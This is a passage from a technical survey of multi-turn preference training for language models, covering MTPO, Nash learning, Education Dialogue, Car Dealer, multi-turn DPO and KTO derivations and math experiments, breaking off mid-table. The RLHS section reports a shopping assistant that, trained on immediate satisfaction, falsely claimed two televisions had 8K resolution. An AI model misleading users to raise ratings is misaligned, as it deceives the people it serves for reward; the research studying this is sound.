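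For language models, Wu and colleagues simplify the method by replacing the partition function with a constant, chosen so that a tie leaves the policy unchanged. They also estimate the Q-value only by comparing replies to the same conversation at the current turn, so the training signal is a turn-level preference. On MT-bench-101, a test of multi-turn dialogue that GPT-4o mini scored from 1 to 10, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began at 6.22. After three rounds, MPO reached 6.73 and OMPO 6.78. SPPO, a self-play method that compared complete conversations, reached 6.58, and iterative DPO peaked at 6.36 before falling to 5.39. When Wu and colleagues instead estimated MPO's Q-value from the rest of the conversation, the win rate was slightly higher in the first two rounds and about the same at the end. The gains from MPO and OMPO are therefore weak evidence for planning ahead. The abstract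 of the December 2025 journal version presents only OMPO.

### Later work on Nash learning

Most of the theory since then concerns the game more than conversations. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the KL penalty and use an optimistic update with which the last policy still converges. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, provided some Nash policy gives every reply a positive probability. The three-way cycle meets this condition, but the clarifying-question example doesn't, because its Nash policy without the penalty never asks the question. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the single opponent with a population of policies and keeps the mirror-descent update.

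The set-up most similar to MTPO's comes from image generation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies mirror descent to diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps, and assumes that preferences depend only on the finished picture. MTPO makes the same assumption about finished conversations, but in a conversation a user intervenes between the steps, which doesn't happen in image generation.

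Exploration may matter most for dialogue. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative Nash learning can become exponentially less efficient as the KL weight shrinks, because sampling from the current policy may not explore enough. The paper's method, ENPO, adds deliberate exploration and removes this exponential dependence. The same problem arises when a dialogue policy has almost stopped asking questions. It collects hardly any conversations in which a user answers one, so it has little chance to learn that asking has become worthwhile.

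## Does judging whole conversations train better models than judging single replies?

Reading two finished conversations takes a judge much longer than reading two replies. The main argument for the extra effort is that early judgements can mislead, as with the clarifying question and the seller's high opening price. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators prefer a complete answer that assumes what the user meant over a question that delays the answer. More labels would average out random errors but would not correct a consistent bias against questions or high prices.

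But judging whole conversations brings the problem of credit assignment. Only experiments can show which matters more.

### Education Dialogue

Lang and colleagues created Education Dialogue, in which a language model teaches a simulated student. They prompted Google's large Gemini Ultra model to write whole lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns on topics such as photosynthesis and the French Revolution. Each prompt gave the student a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities or class discussion, and a reaction to other methods, such as getting anxious or rude. The teacher also had a preferred style and did not know the student's in advance. In a lesson on the solar system, the student asks for something hands-on and the teacher suggests building a scale model out of balls. In another, on foreshadowing, the student asks to act out a scene and the teacher refuses.

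They then fine-tuned two smaller models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. Both came from T5, an older Google model family, in sizes of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Gemini supplied the preferences by reading two finished lessons and choosing the better one. Their prompt described a good lesson as clear, enthusiastic and participatory, with a student who feels comfortable asking questions and disagreeing, and they instructed Gemini to consider more than whether the student understood the topic.

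For comparison, Lang and colleagues collected two kinds of turn-level preference, both between two replies that the teacher model wrote at the same point in a lesson. For "rated" replies, Gemini read the lesson up to that point and predicted which reply would lead to a better interaction. For "played-out" replies, the models continued the lesson to its end from each reply, and the judge compared the two finished lessons. The researchers trained one policy with RLHF and one with Nash-MD on each kind of label. The rated replies are a fairly strong baseline because Gemini was explicitly asked about the rest of the lesson, whereas many annotators are asked only which reply is better.

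The table gives the main win rates. Single-turn RLHF means RLHF on ratings of individual replies. The Flan-T5 judge is a smaller model whose judgments Lang and colleagues checked against Gemini's.

| Comparison | Flan-T5 judge | Gemini judge, 770M models | Gemini judge, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 65% | 72% | 93–95% |
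| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 59% | 71% | 86% |

One cell is a range because the two published entries for that pair, 0.951 and 0.069, do not sum to one.

The first row gives the most direct comparison because both methods reduce preferences to a reward. MTPO-τ also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, so its lead over single-turn RLHF has two possible causes. But the first row's result is also the least stable. The 60% has a standard deviation of 6 points across training runs, and Gemini's ratings showed only a slight advantage with the smaller models. The evidence is stronger among methods that use a general preference model. MTPO-τ beat Nash-MD 76% of the time when Nash-MD had learned from rated replies and 73% when it had learned from played-out ones, with standard deviations below 3 points.

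Training on turn-level labels still improved the teacher model. All four policies trained this way beat the starting model in at least 65% of comparisons. Single-turn RLHF beat it in 84%, more than multi-turn RLHF (79%) but less than MTPO-τ (91%). Yet single-turn RLHF lost to multi-turn RLHF head to head. A single score per method can't account for both results, so the ranking of these two methods depends partly on the opponent.

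### Why did the turn-level methods lose?

Lang and colleagues suggest that turn-level reward and preference models are inaccurate because the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to capture. Playing the replies out leaves the judge nothing to predict, so it should have helped if bad predictions were the main problem. But RLHF on played-out replies won only 48.5% of comparisons with RLHF on rated replies, and the figure for Nash-MD was 49%.

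Noise could have hidden an improvement, though. A single playout shows what one student did once, and, as with the clarifying question, the result can depend more on the user than on the reply. Running several playouts per reply would show whether noise was the problem.

Their next explanation is that turn-level labels go out of date. A played-out label depends on the policy that finished the lesson after the reply, and training soon changes that policy. Suppose an early policy in the clarifying-question example makes poor use of the user's answer, so the clarified conversation is worth 2 instead of 10. Asking is then worth $0.4\times 2 = 0.8$ on average, against 3 for answering directly, and the labels correctly rank answering directly higher. Once the policy learns to use the answer well, asking is worth 4, but the old labels still rank it lower. A judgement of a finished conversation does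 not go out of date like this, because it doesn't depend on how a policy would continue the conversation. This seems the most plausible of the explanations, since it would also account for the failure of the played-out labels. Refreshing the labels as the policy changes would test it directly. REFUEL, a later method that compares paired continuations, does refresh them.

They also point out that turn-level labels compare only replies to the same conversation so far, never outcomes on different paths. This matters when preferences are circular, as the example with conversations A, B and C showed. It could help explain why Nash-MD lost to MTPO, but it explains the gap between the two RLHF versions less well, since both turn preferences into scores anyway. We also can't tell from win rates between methods whether Gemini's judgements of individual lessons were circular.

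### Car Dealer

The other experiment uses Car Dealer, a bargaining task in which one language model sells a car to another. The task comes from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a collection of text games and dialogues for reinforcement learning. In a sample conversation, the customer asks for a Honda SUV with a backup camera, declines to hear the details and wants to know the price.

Lang and colleagues used a Flan-T5 model to extract the sale price from each finished conversation. They used that price as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. For MTPO, they used only a preference between two conversations, which they computed from the two prices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

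| Source of feedback | Method | Average reward (price) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, throughout training | Reinforcement learning on the price | 58.4 |
| Exact, throughout training | MTPO | 57.1 |
| Model learned from comparisons | RLHF | 53.2 |
| Model learned from comparisons | MTPO | 58.6 |

These are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 to 0.3. With exact feedback, using preferences instead of prices gave results about 2% worse. Maximising the win rate can worsen results much more, as it did in the clarifying-question example.

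MTPO's 10% lead over RLHF in the lower half of the table is surprising, because the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. Lang and colleagues think a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. But better generalisation can't explain why MTPO also did better with a learned preference model than with exact preferences. Some of these differences may come from training details.

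Car Dealer does not test the argument about high opening prices, because every method trained the dealer on the final price. No dealer was trained by a rater who saw only the opening offer.

Both experiments used small models that were already old in 2024, and both simulated the other party. In Education Dialogue, Gemini also wrote the lessons, labelled them and judged the results. Lang and colleagues reply that the goal in this environment is to match Gemini's preferences, so human ratings would only be a proxy. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer these lessons or learn more from them.

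### Judging after the outcome is known

Other researchers still label single replies, but base the labels on how the conversation turns out. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with factual questions that people interpret differently. For each question, a model proposed several clarifying questions, simulated users answered them, and the model then gave its final answers. The preferred clarifying question was the one that led the most users to the answer they wanted. For comparison, a second set of labels came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, which scored the clarifying questions without access to the turns that followed.

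They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on each set of labels, then measured how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted, using F1, a score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before preference training | Labels from the single-turn reward model | Labels from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

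Training on the outcome labels led to scores 4 to 6 points higher than training on the single-turn labels. Part of this gain may be unrelated to timing, because the outcome labels used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *CollabLLM*. They scored each reply by the average result of simulated conversations that continued from it, which estimates its Q-value. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to help people write documents and compared this score with scores of the immediate reply, including one that used the same components without looking ahead. Looking ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement.

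They also recorded a case that fits the argument about clarifying questions. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The other reply asked about the user's requirements. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code, although it was wrong. A score based only on whether the code was correct gave both replies zero. The look-ahead score was much higher for the question.

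A model can also learn to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the baselines, and people spent 10.4% less time. The baselines were the original model and a version prompted to ask questions, so the study doesn't show whether the gains came from looking ahead or from training in general.

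Even at the end of a conversation, it can be too early to judge whether the assistant helped. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on judgements of complete interactions. In one condition, a simulated customer judged the assistant right after deciding what to buy. In the other, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out. The researchers measured true utility separately, scoring −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. With immediate judgements, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With delayed judgements, both satisfaction and utility rose. So the benefit of judging a whole conversation depends on whether its consequences are visible by the end, which they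 often aren't in tutoring or medical advice.

### Comparisons on newer models

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared the two kinds of feedback on Qwen2.5 3B, using the same judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm. The single-turn version added one reply to each real conversation, and the judges scored that reply. The multi-turn versions talked with a simulated user for up to five exchanges, and the judges scored the whole conversation.

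On WildBench, a test built from real requests, the single-turn assistant beat all three assistants trained with a language model prompted to act as a user, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons. Against an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, the single-turn assistant won 49%, a tie. WildBench favours single-turn training because it scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, so a useful question gets no credit for improving later replies. When the assistants instead held whole conversations with five different simulated users, the one trained with the realistic simulator scored higher than the single-turn one every time, by 0.9 to 2.2 points on scores in the 80s. The best of those trained with prompted models ranged from 4.1 points below the single-turn assistant to 1.0 above. Whole-conversation feedback can therefore do worse than single-turn feedback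 if the conversations are unrealistic.

*UserRL* (2025) trained Qwen3 models on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion, where the environment rewards progress turn by turn. Training collapsed when each turn received only its own reward. Most turns earn nothing, including the clarifying questions that make later success possible. The best method scored the conversation as a whole, with more weight on early progress, and gave every turn the same credit. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 with this method, compared with 0.554 and 0.534 under two schemes that gave different turns different credit, and 0.508 when the conversation score was a plain sum of the rewards.

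Two studies of search agents support rewarding individual turns. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained several cooperating agents to look up facts, and rewarded each turn by how much it improved the answer. With only the final reward, performance fell by an average of 3.9% on questions that needed one fact and 15.2% on questions that needed several. This probably differs from the *UserRL* result because a search step often improves the answer immediately, whereas a clarifying question helps only after the user replies. The turn-level reward also measured progress against a known answer, so no rater had to guess how much a turn had helped. *TRACE* (2026) found that turn-level rewards worked best as a moderate addition to the reward for the final result. When they were weighted too heavily, apparent progress could count for more than a correct answer.

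A training method can also judge a conversation by how it turns out and still credit individual turns. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains models for social situations, a language model reads the finished dialogue and scores each utterance by its contribution to the outcome. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to draw out what a user wants, and gives each question a look-ahead value plus a capped bonus for the information it immediately obtains. A question that obtains nothing new receives the average look-ahead value at that point in the conversation, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.

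## Can DPO be applied to a whole conversation?

MTPO needs a preference model, a critic and a steady supply of new conversations. DPO needs only labelled pairs, so it would be attractive for dialogue if its derivation still held with more than one reply. Xiong and colleagues worked out when it does. They were training models to solve mathematics problems by writing programs and reading the output, but their derivation covers any exchange between a policy and an environment, and the environment can be a human user.

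### Solving two turns backwards

In a conversation with two model replies, the model gives reply $a_1$ in state $s_1$, the user's answer leads to state $s_2$, and the model gives its last reply $a_2$. The finished conversation has utility $u$. The objective is the average utility minus a KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, at each reply.

Start at the end. Once $s_2$ is known, nothing random remains except the model's own choice, so the last turn is the single-reply problem that DPO solves, with $u$ as the reward:

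$$\pi^*(a_2\mid s_2)=\frac{1}{Z(s_2)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid s_2)\,e^{u/\beta}, \qquad V(s_2)=\beta\log Z(s_2).$$

The value $V(s_2)$ is the highest penalised utility that any policy can reach from $s_2$. At the first turn, $s_2$ depends on the user's next message as well as on the reply $a_1$, so the Q-value of $a_1$ is the average of $V(s_2)$ over the messages the user might send, $Q(s_1,a_1)=\mathbb{E}[V(s_2)\mid s_1,a_1]$. With this Q-value as the reward, the first turn is another single-reply problem. Its solution is $\pi^*(a_1\mid s_1)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid s_1)\,e^{Q(s_1,a_1)/\beta}$, and its value $V(s_1)$ is again $\beta$ times the logarithm of the partition function. A longer conversation needs more steps of the same kind.

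Taking logarithms, as in DPO, gives one equation per turn:

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_2\mid s_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2\mid s_2)}+V(s_2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s_2)\mid s_1,a_1]=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid s_1)}+V(s_1).$$

The left equation contains the value of the state that the user's message actually produced. The right one contains the average over the states it could have produced. Adding the two and rearranging splits the utility into three terms:

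$$u=\underbrace{\beta\sum_{h=1}^{2}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}}_{A}\;+\;\underbrace{V(s_1)}_{B}\;+\;\underbrace{V(s_2)-\mathbb{E}[V(s_2)\mid s_1,a_1]}_{C}.$$

Term A is the sum of the log-ratios, which a language model can compute. Term B is the value of the prompt, which cancels when we subtract the utilities of two conversations that start from the same prompt. Term C measures how much better or worse the user's messages turned out than expected. With $H$ turns, it is a sum of $H-1$ such differences, one for each message between replies.

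With a code interpreter, luck plays no part. The same program gives the same output, so the actual next state is the expected one and C is zero. The partition functions of the later turns, which don't cancel between two conversations, then drop out within each conversation, because $V(s_2)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the log-ratios remain in the difference of utilities, and the Bradley-Terry model turns them into the multi-turn DPO loss, M-DPO:

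$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}}=-\sum_{(\tau^w,\tau^l)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^w\mid s_h^w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h^l\mid s_h^l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\tau^w$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau^l$ the rejected one.

A quicker way to get the same formula is to put the probability of a whole trajectory into the ordinary DPO loss, where the factors for the environment's messages cancel. But this shortcut hides the condition on C. Ordinary DPO assumes that training can move probability freely among all outputs, which here include the user's messages. The ideal distribution over whole conversations would contain more users who answer questions, which no policy can bring about.

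### What a random user does to the loss

The clarifying-question example shows what happens when C is not zero. Let the reference policy ask and answer with probability 0.5 each, let $\beta=1$, and suppose the model has no further choices after its first reply. The Q-values are 4 for asking and 3 for answering, so the best policy asks with probability $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. The value of the prompt is $\log(0.5e^4+0.5e^3)\approx3.62$, and the three terms are:

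| Conversation | Utility | A (log-ratio) | B (value of the prompt) | C (luck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | −0.62 | 3.62 | 0 |
| Question, user replies | 10 | 0.38 | 3.62 | 6 |
| Question, user leaves | 0 | 0.38 | 3.62 | −4 |

Luck averages to zero ($0.4\times6-0.6\times4=0$), but it still matters however much data there is, because C affects the labels through the sigmoid. The correct log-ratio difference between asking and answering is $0.38-(-0.62)=1$. M-DPO has to fit every comparison between a question and a direct answer with a single value of this difference, $d$. The question wins 42.8% of those comparisons, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.428$, which gives $d\approx-0.29$. The trained model therefore asks 43% of the time instead of 73%.

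Collecting more pairs only makes the estimate of −0.29 more precise. Weakening the KL penalty makes the problem worse, because the loss fits $\beta d$. At $\beta=0.1$ the model would ask about 5% of the time, when it should ask almost always. Xiong and colleagues therefore call the loss biased for chat and say it cannot lead to the optimal policy there. They also bound the likely size of C by a multiple of the square root of the summed variances of the environment's effects, so the error can be larger in a long conversation with an unpredictable user than in a short one.

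MTPO also favoured the direct answer, but it is designed to maximise the win rate, and the direct answer has a higher win rate. M-DPO is derived from an objective that maximises average utility, which it failed to do here.

The same error can also make a model guess too often. Suppose the example is reversed, so that a confident guess ends 3 points better than a careful answer in 60% of conversations and 7 points worse in the other 40%. The guess is a point worse on average, and the best policy would guess 27% of the time. M-DPO would learn to guess 57% of the time, because the sigmoid makes a 7-point loss count only slightly more than a 3-point gain.

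### Do judges count luck?

All this assumes that judges score a conversation by how it turned out. They might instead score the model's decisions, without penalising bad luck. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) formalises this as a regret model, in which a judge prefers the conversation where the model's choices lost less value compared with the best available ones. Judging by regret and judging by outcome give the same preferences when the environment is deterministic and both conversations start from the same state and run to their end. Terms B and C also disappear from a comparison under those conditions.

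If judges go by regret, the sum of log-ratios is the right score even with a random user. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) derives a loss from this and describes its KL version as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. In the example, such a judge would prefer the question 73% of the time, whatever the user did next, and M-DPO would learn the correct policy. But the judge would then have to prefer a conversation the user abandoned to a useful answer just as often.

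Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people do judge roughly this way. Drawing on psychology, they say that people assess a piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the reasoner could have done. That is plausible for unfinished work, but judges of a finished conversation can see how it ended, and most will probably let the ending affect their ratings. Developers could tell them to ignore the ending and rate each decision on the information the model had at the time, but judges would then again have to predict how users usually react, which judging whole conversations was supposed to make unnecessary.

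A conversation can end badly because the user was difficult or because the policy that produced it failed to use a good answer from the user. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that, without information about which policy produced the data, a method can attribute a bad outcome to the environment when a weak policy caused it. It therefore labels each trajectory with the policy that produced it. Kim and colleagues' method likewise measures regret under the policy that generated the data.

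So the bias depends on the labels as well as on the user. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), for instance, applies trajectory-level DPO to dialogues in which the assistant asks for missing details and the user supplies them. In such a dataset, chance variation in the user's replies can distort labels that depend on whether the task got done, but not labels that depend only on whether the assistant behaved correctly.

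### Why a reward model avoids the bias

A reward model takes the user's messages as input along with the model's replies, so it can give 10 to a conversation in which the user answered and 0 to one in which the user left, even if the model's first reply, a question, was the same in both. Reinforcement learning then averages these scores and gives asking a value of 4. M-DPO cannot represent the difference between the two conversations because its implicit score is a sum of log-ratios for the model's own replies. It has to average the wins and losses first and then convert that average into a log-ratio, which gives a different result from averaging the scores because the sigmoid is curved.

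The reward model still has to get the scores right. With the noisy raters described earlier, who choose at random 10% of the time, a reward model that ignored the noise also ranked asking below answering.

Xiong and colleagues propose to repair M-DPO by estimating C and adding it to the loss as a margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(A_\theta(\tau^w)-A_\theta(\tau^l)+C(\tau^w)-C(\tau^l)\Big),$$

where $A_\theta$ is the sum of log-ratios, times $\beta$, under the policy in training. A value network, trained beforehand, would supply $V$ for each state, and sampling would supply the average over the user's possible messages. In the example this works perfectly. When the user replies, the question should win with probability $\sigma(7)$ and the loss fits $\sigma(d+6)$. When the user leaves, the question should win with probability $\sigma(-3)$ and the loss fits $\sigma(d-4)$. Both give $d=1$.

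But the margin has to be accurate. If the value network estimated the direction of the luck correctly but only half its size, so that C was 3 and −2, the best fit would be $d\approx-0.32$ and the model would ask 42% of the time, which is no better than with no margin. If it estimated 80% of the size, the model would ask 57% of the time.

The repair also removes most of what made DPO attractive. The value network's equations start from the utility of the finished conversation, so developers who have only preference labels must first fit a reward model. They also need a person or model to play the user so that they can average over the user's possible messages. With a reward model, a value network and a simulated user, they could run ordinary reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues say that the distinction between the two approaches becomes less clear here, and they leave the method to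 future work.

### Has anyone built the repair?

No later method appears to have built this margin for dialogue. Several come near it.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduces OREO, a method that trains a policy and a value model together. Its central equation sets the drop in value from one state to the next equal to the reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio. This equation is exact only when the next state is certain. *ShiQ* (2025) starts from similar equations but needs no separate value network, and its tests include a multi-turn benchmark.

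One can also replace the sigmoid with a squared error. Suppose a reward model has already scored the finished conversations, and the question leads the direct answer by 7 points with probability 0.4 and by −3 points with probability 0.6. A least-squares fit averages out the luck and gives $0.4\times7-0.6\times3=1$, which is the correct log-ratio difference. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this property in REFUEL, the method introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also fits log-ratios by least squares, for agents whose training data come from slightly outdated copies of the policy. Zhang proves that the gradient can be computed from final results without a critic, even when tool outputs are random, and from one trajectory per prompt. Both methods need a numerical score for each finished conversation.

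The closest use of a value model with DPO in real dialogue is in a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logged conversations to make 39 predictions about what the user will do, such as report an insight, complain, or return within some number of days, with some behaviours predicted over several time spans. A reply's value is a weighted sum of these predictions. They took the replies with the lowest values, sampled alternatives from the model that wrote them, and ran DPO on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-valued candidates. In a live test, users of the resulting model came back significantly more often.

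This avoids having to estimate term C. Both candidate replies follow the same conversation history, so the partition function cancels, and the label comes from a predicted average over users rather than one user's behavior. However, the pairs are turn-level preferences, and they are only as good as the value model and the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that predicted return alone barely distinguished candidate replies, and they had to add many more immediate signals.

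An alternative is to change what the loss compares. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that extending DPO to several steps is not straightforward because changing the policy also changes which states it reaches. Its version and DMPO, a loss for fixed datasets, both compare how often each policy reaches a state and gives a particular reply there. We can compute the probability of a reply from a language model, but not how often conversations with users will reach a given point, so this approach also needs approximations.

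### Masking and M-KTO

In practice, M-DPO differs from ordinary DPO on a whole transcript only in that its loss skips every token the user or the tool wrote. Without this mask, the loss includes the model's probabilities for the interpreter's output, and training rewards the model for predicting that output in winning trajectories and for not predicting it in losing ones. Xiong and colleagues found cases in which badly written code produced long, garbled output, which the unmasked loss would have trained the model to predict. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), which trains models on many kinds of multi-turn tasks, uses the same masked loss and explains that it chose DPO because it needs little compute.

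Xiong and colleagues also adapt KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a method that needs no pairs. Each trajectory only has a label, desirable or undesirable. Write $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the sum of log-ratios over the model's replies. The M-KTO loss is the average of $\lambda-v(\tau)$, where

$$v(\tau)=\begin{cases}\lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(R_\theta(\tau)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-R_\theta(\tau))\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

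The reference point $z_0$ is the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy over whole trajectories. The weight $\lambda$ is $\lambda_+$ for desirable trajectories and $\lambda_-$ for undesirable ones, and both were set to 1 in the experiments. Training pushes the log-ratios of desirable trajectories above the reference point and those of undesirable ones below it.

M-KTO would suit logged conversations, which rarely come in pairs with the same opening. But like M-DPO, it assumes that C is zero, and term B does not cancel because there is no second trajectory. M-KTO must use the same reference point for easy and hard prompts.

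### Training in rounds

Xiong and colleagues train in rounds. In each round, two policies produce trajectories from the same prompts, a checker or judge labels them, and M-DPO or M-KTO trains the main policy on the results. The main policy is trained to perform as well as possible. The second, called the exploration policy, produces trajectories that differ from the main policy's, because the main policy can learn nothing from two near-identical attempts. Simple ways to get this variety are to sample from older checkpoints, raise the sampling temperature, or draw many attempts and keep the best and the worst.

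The paper's theorem covers a more demanding version of the algorithm than the practical one. This version fits models of the utility and the environment, uses both to plan, and explores with the policy that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. Under standard assumptions, its total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds even in a random environment, because this version models the environment explicitly instead of relying on M-DPO. We can infer little about the practical algorithm from this result. The bound on the shortfall also contains the factor $2+e^{B}+e^{-B}$, where $B$ is the range of the utilities. This factor is about 22,000 when the range is 10, as in the clarifying-question example.

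Fresh data may matter more with users than with interpreters. In a deterministic environment, the log-ratios of the best policy add up to $(u-V(s_1))/\beta$, so the probability of a trajectory under the best policy is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference. A large enough sample from the reference will therefore contain whatever the best policy would do. In a random environment, the sum also includes C, and this limit no longer holds. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves a weaker guarantee that an event with probability $p$ under the best policy has a probability under the reference of at least a constant times $p$ raised to a power above 1. The power grows as the KL penalty weakens. Uncommon but important exchanges can therefore be much rarer in the reference's data than they would be under the best policy.

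### A fixed or an updated reference?

Each round also needs a reference policy. Developers can use the initial model throughout, so that every round optimizes the policy while keeping it close to that model. Or they can use the policy from the previous round, which limits only how far the policy moves in each round.

Updating the reference makes the procedure a form of mirror descent. Each round maximises utility minus a penalty for moving away from the last policy, like MTPO's update without the pull towards the original model. One difference is that MTPO's Q-values assume the current policy will finish the conversation, while M-DPO's assume that the improved policy will. In a deterministic environment with perfect fitting, every round multiplies the probability of a trajectory by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds

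$$\pi_T(\tau\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,e^{T u/\beta}.$$

Suppose the initial model solves a problem half the time, a correct solution has utility 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\beta=1$. If the reference is updated each round, the success rate rises to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. With a fixed reference, it stays at 73% after the first round. Updating the reference effectively lowers the KL weight each round, toward zero. This is desirable when the utility is exact, as with a checked answer, but risky when it comes from a learned model.

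### The experiments

The experiments date from 2024 and concern mathematics, not dialogue. Xiong and colleagues used 60,000 training problems derived from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems in fields such as algebra and number theory), split into three sets, one for each of three rounds. They first fine-tuned each model on 510,000 worked examples. In each round, the model attempted every problem 30 times, 20 with the current version and 10 with the previous one, and could call a Python interpreter over up to six turns. They sorted the attempts by final answer and discarded those in which the program had failed but the model still gave the right answer, apparently from memory. They then paired one correct attempt with one incorrect attempt per problem, which yielded 15,000 to 20,000 pairs a round.

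The table gives accuracy averaged over the two test sets. Single-turn iterative DPO follows the same rounds without the mask.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Single-turn iterative DPO | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 61.9 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.6 | 69.2 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

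With M-DPO, Gemma 1.1 solved 83.9% of the GSM8K problems, up from 77.5% after fine-tuning, and its MATH accuracy reached 51.2%, a gain of about 5 points. The mask added 1.2 to 2.4 points. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about one point, but the advantage appeared with all four models.

The choice of reference mattered more. Gemma 1.1 averaged 64.0 with a fixed reference, worse than single-turn DPO, and 67.6 with an updated one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct solutions occupy a small part of what the model could write, so staying close to the original model has little benefit. That explains smaller gains, but not why three rounds with a fixed reference ended below the 65.3 average that M-DPO had reached after one. Both set-ups use the same reference in the first round, so the later rounds apparently did harm. The comparison also isn't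 quite fair, because three updates at a penalty weight of 0.1 constrain the model much less overall than a fixed reference at the same weight, and the paper reports no fixed reference with a smaller weight.

Making the penalty in each round too weak also lowers accuracy. With an updated reference, penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave 81.7%, 83.9% and 82.8% on GSM8K. The smallest weight gave the highest accuracy after the first round but then fell behind, because the model's attempts became too similar to learn from. Sampling only from the current policy had a similar effect. MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%, compared with 51.2% when a third of the attempts came from the previous version.

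M-DPO mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve, rather than teaching them new mathematics. When each model could try a problem more than 16 times and only had to solve it once, the trained models did about as well as the fine-tuned models they started from.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to dialogue. The interpreter is deterministic and the labels come from answer keys, so the experiments avoid both the randomness of users' replies and unreliable judges. Iteration also isn't always enough, even when answers can be checked. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) revisits earlier tests on hard programming problems, in which iterative DPO improved only slightly on ordinary DPO and both fell far short of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

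### Errors that build up over rounds

Updating the reference preserves mistakes as well as progress. If the policy learns something wrong from a round of bad labels, the next round measures its penalty from that flawed policy, so nothing moves the policy back to its earlier behaviour. Fu and Xue (2026) measured this in *TPMM-DPO* with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on single replies. They used a reward model to label the pairs, then flipped a chosen share of the labels at random. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's replies to those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

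| Labels flipped | Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Previous policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
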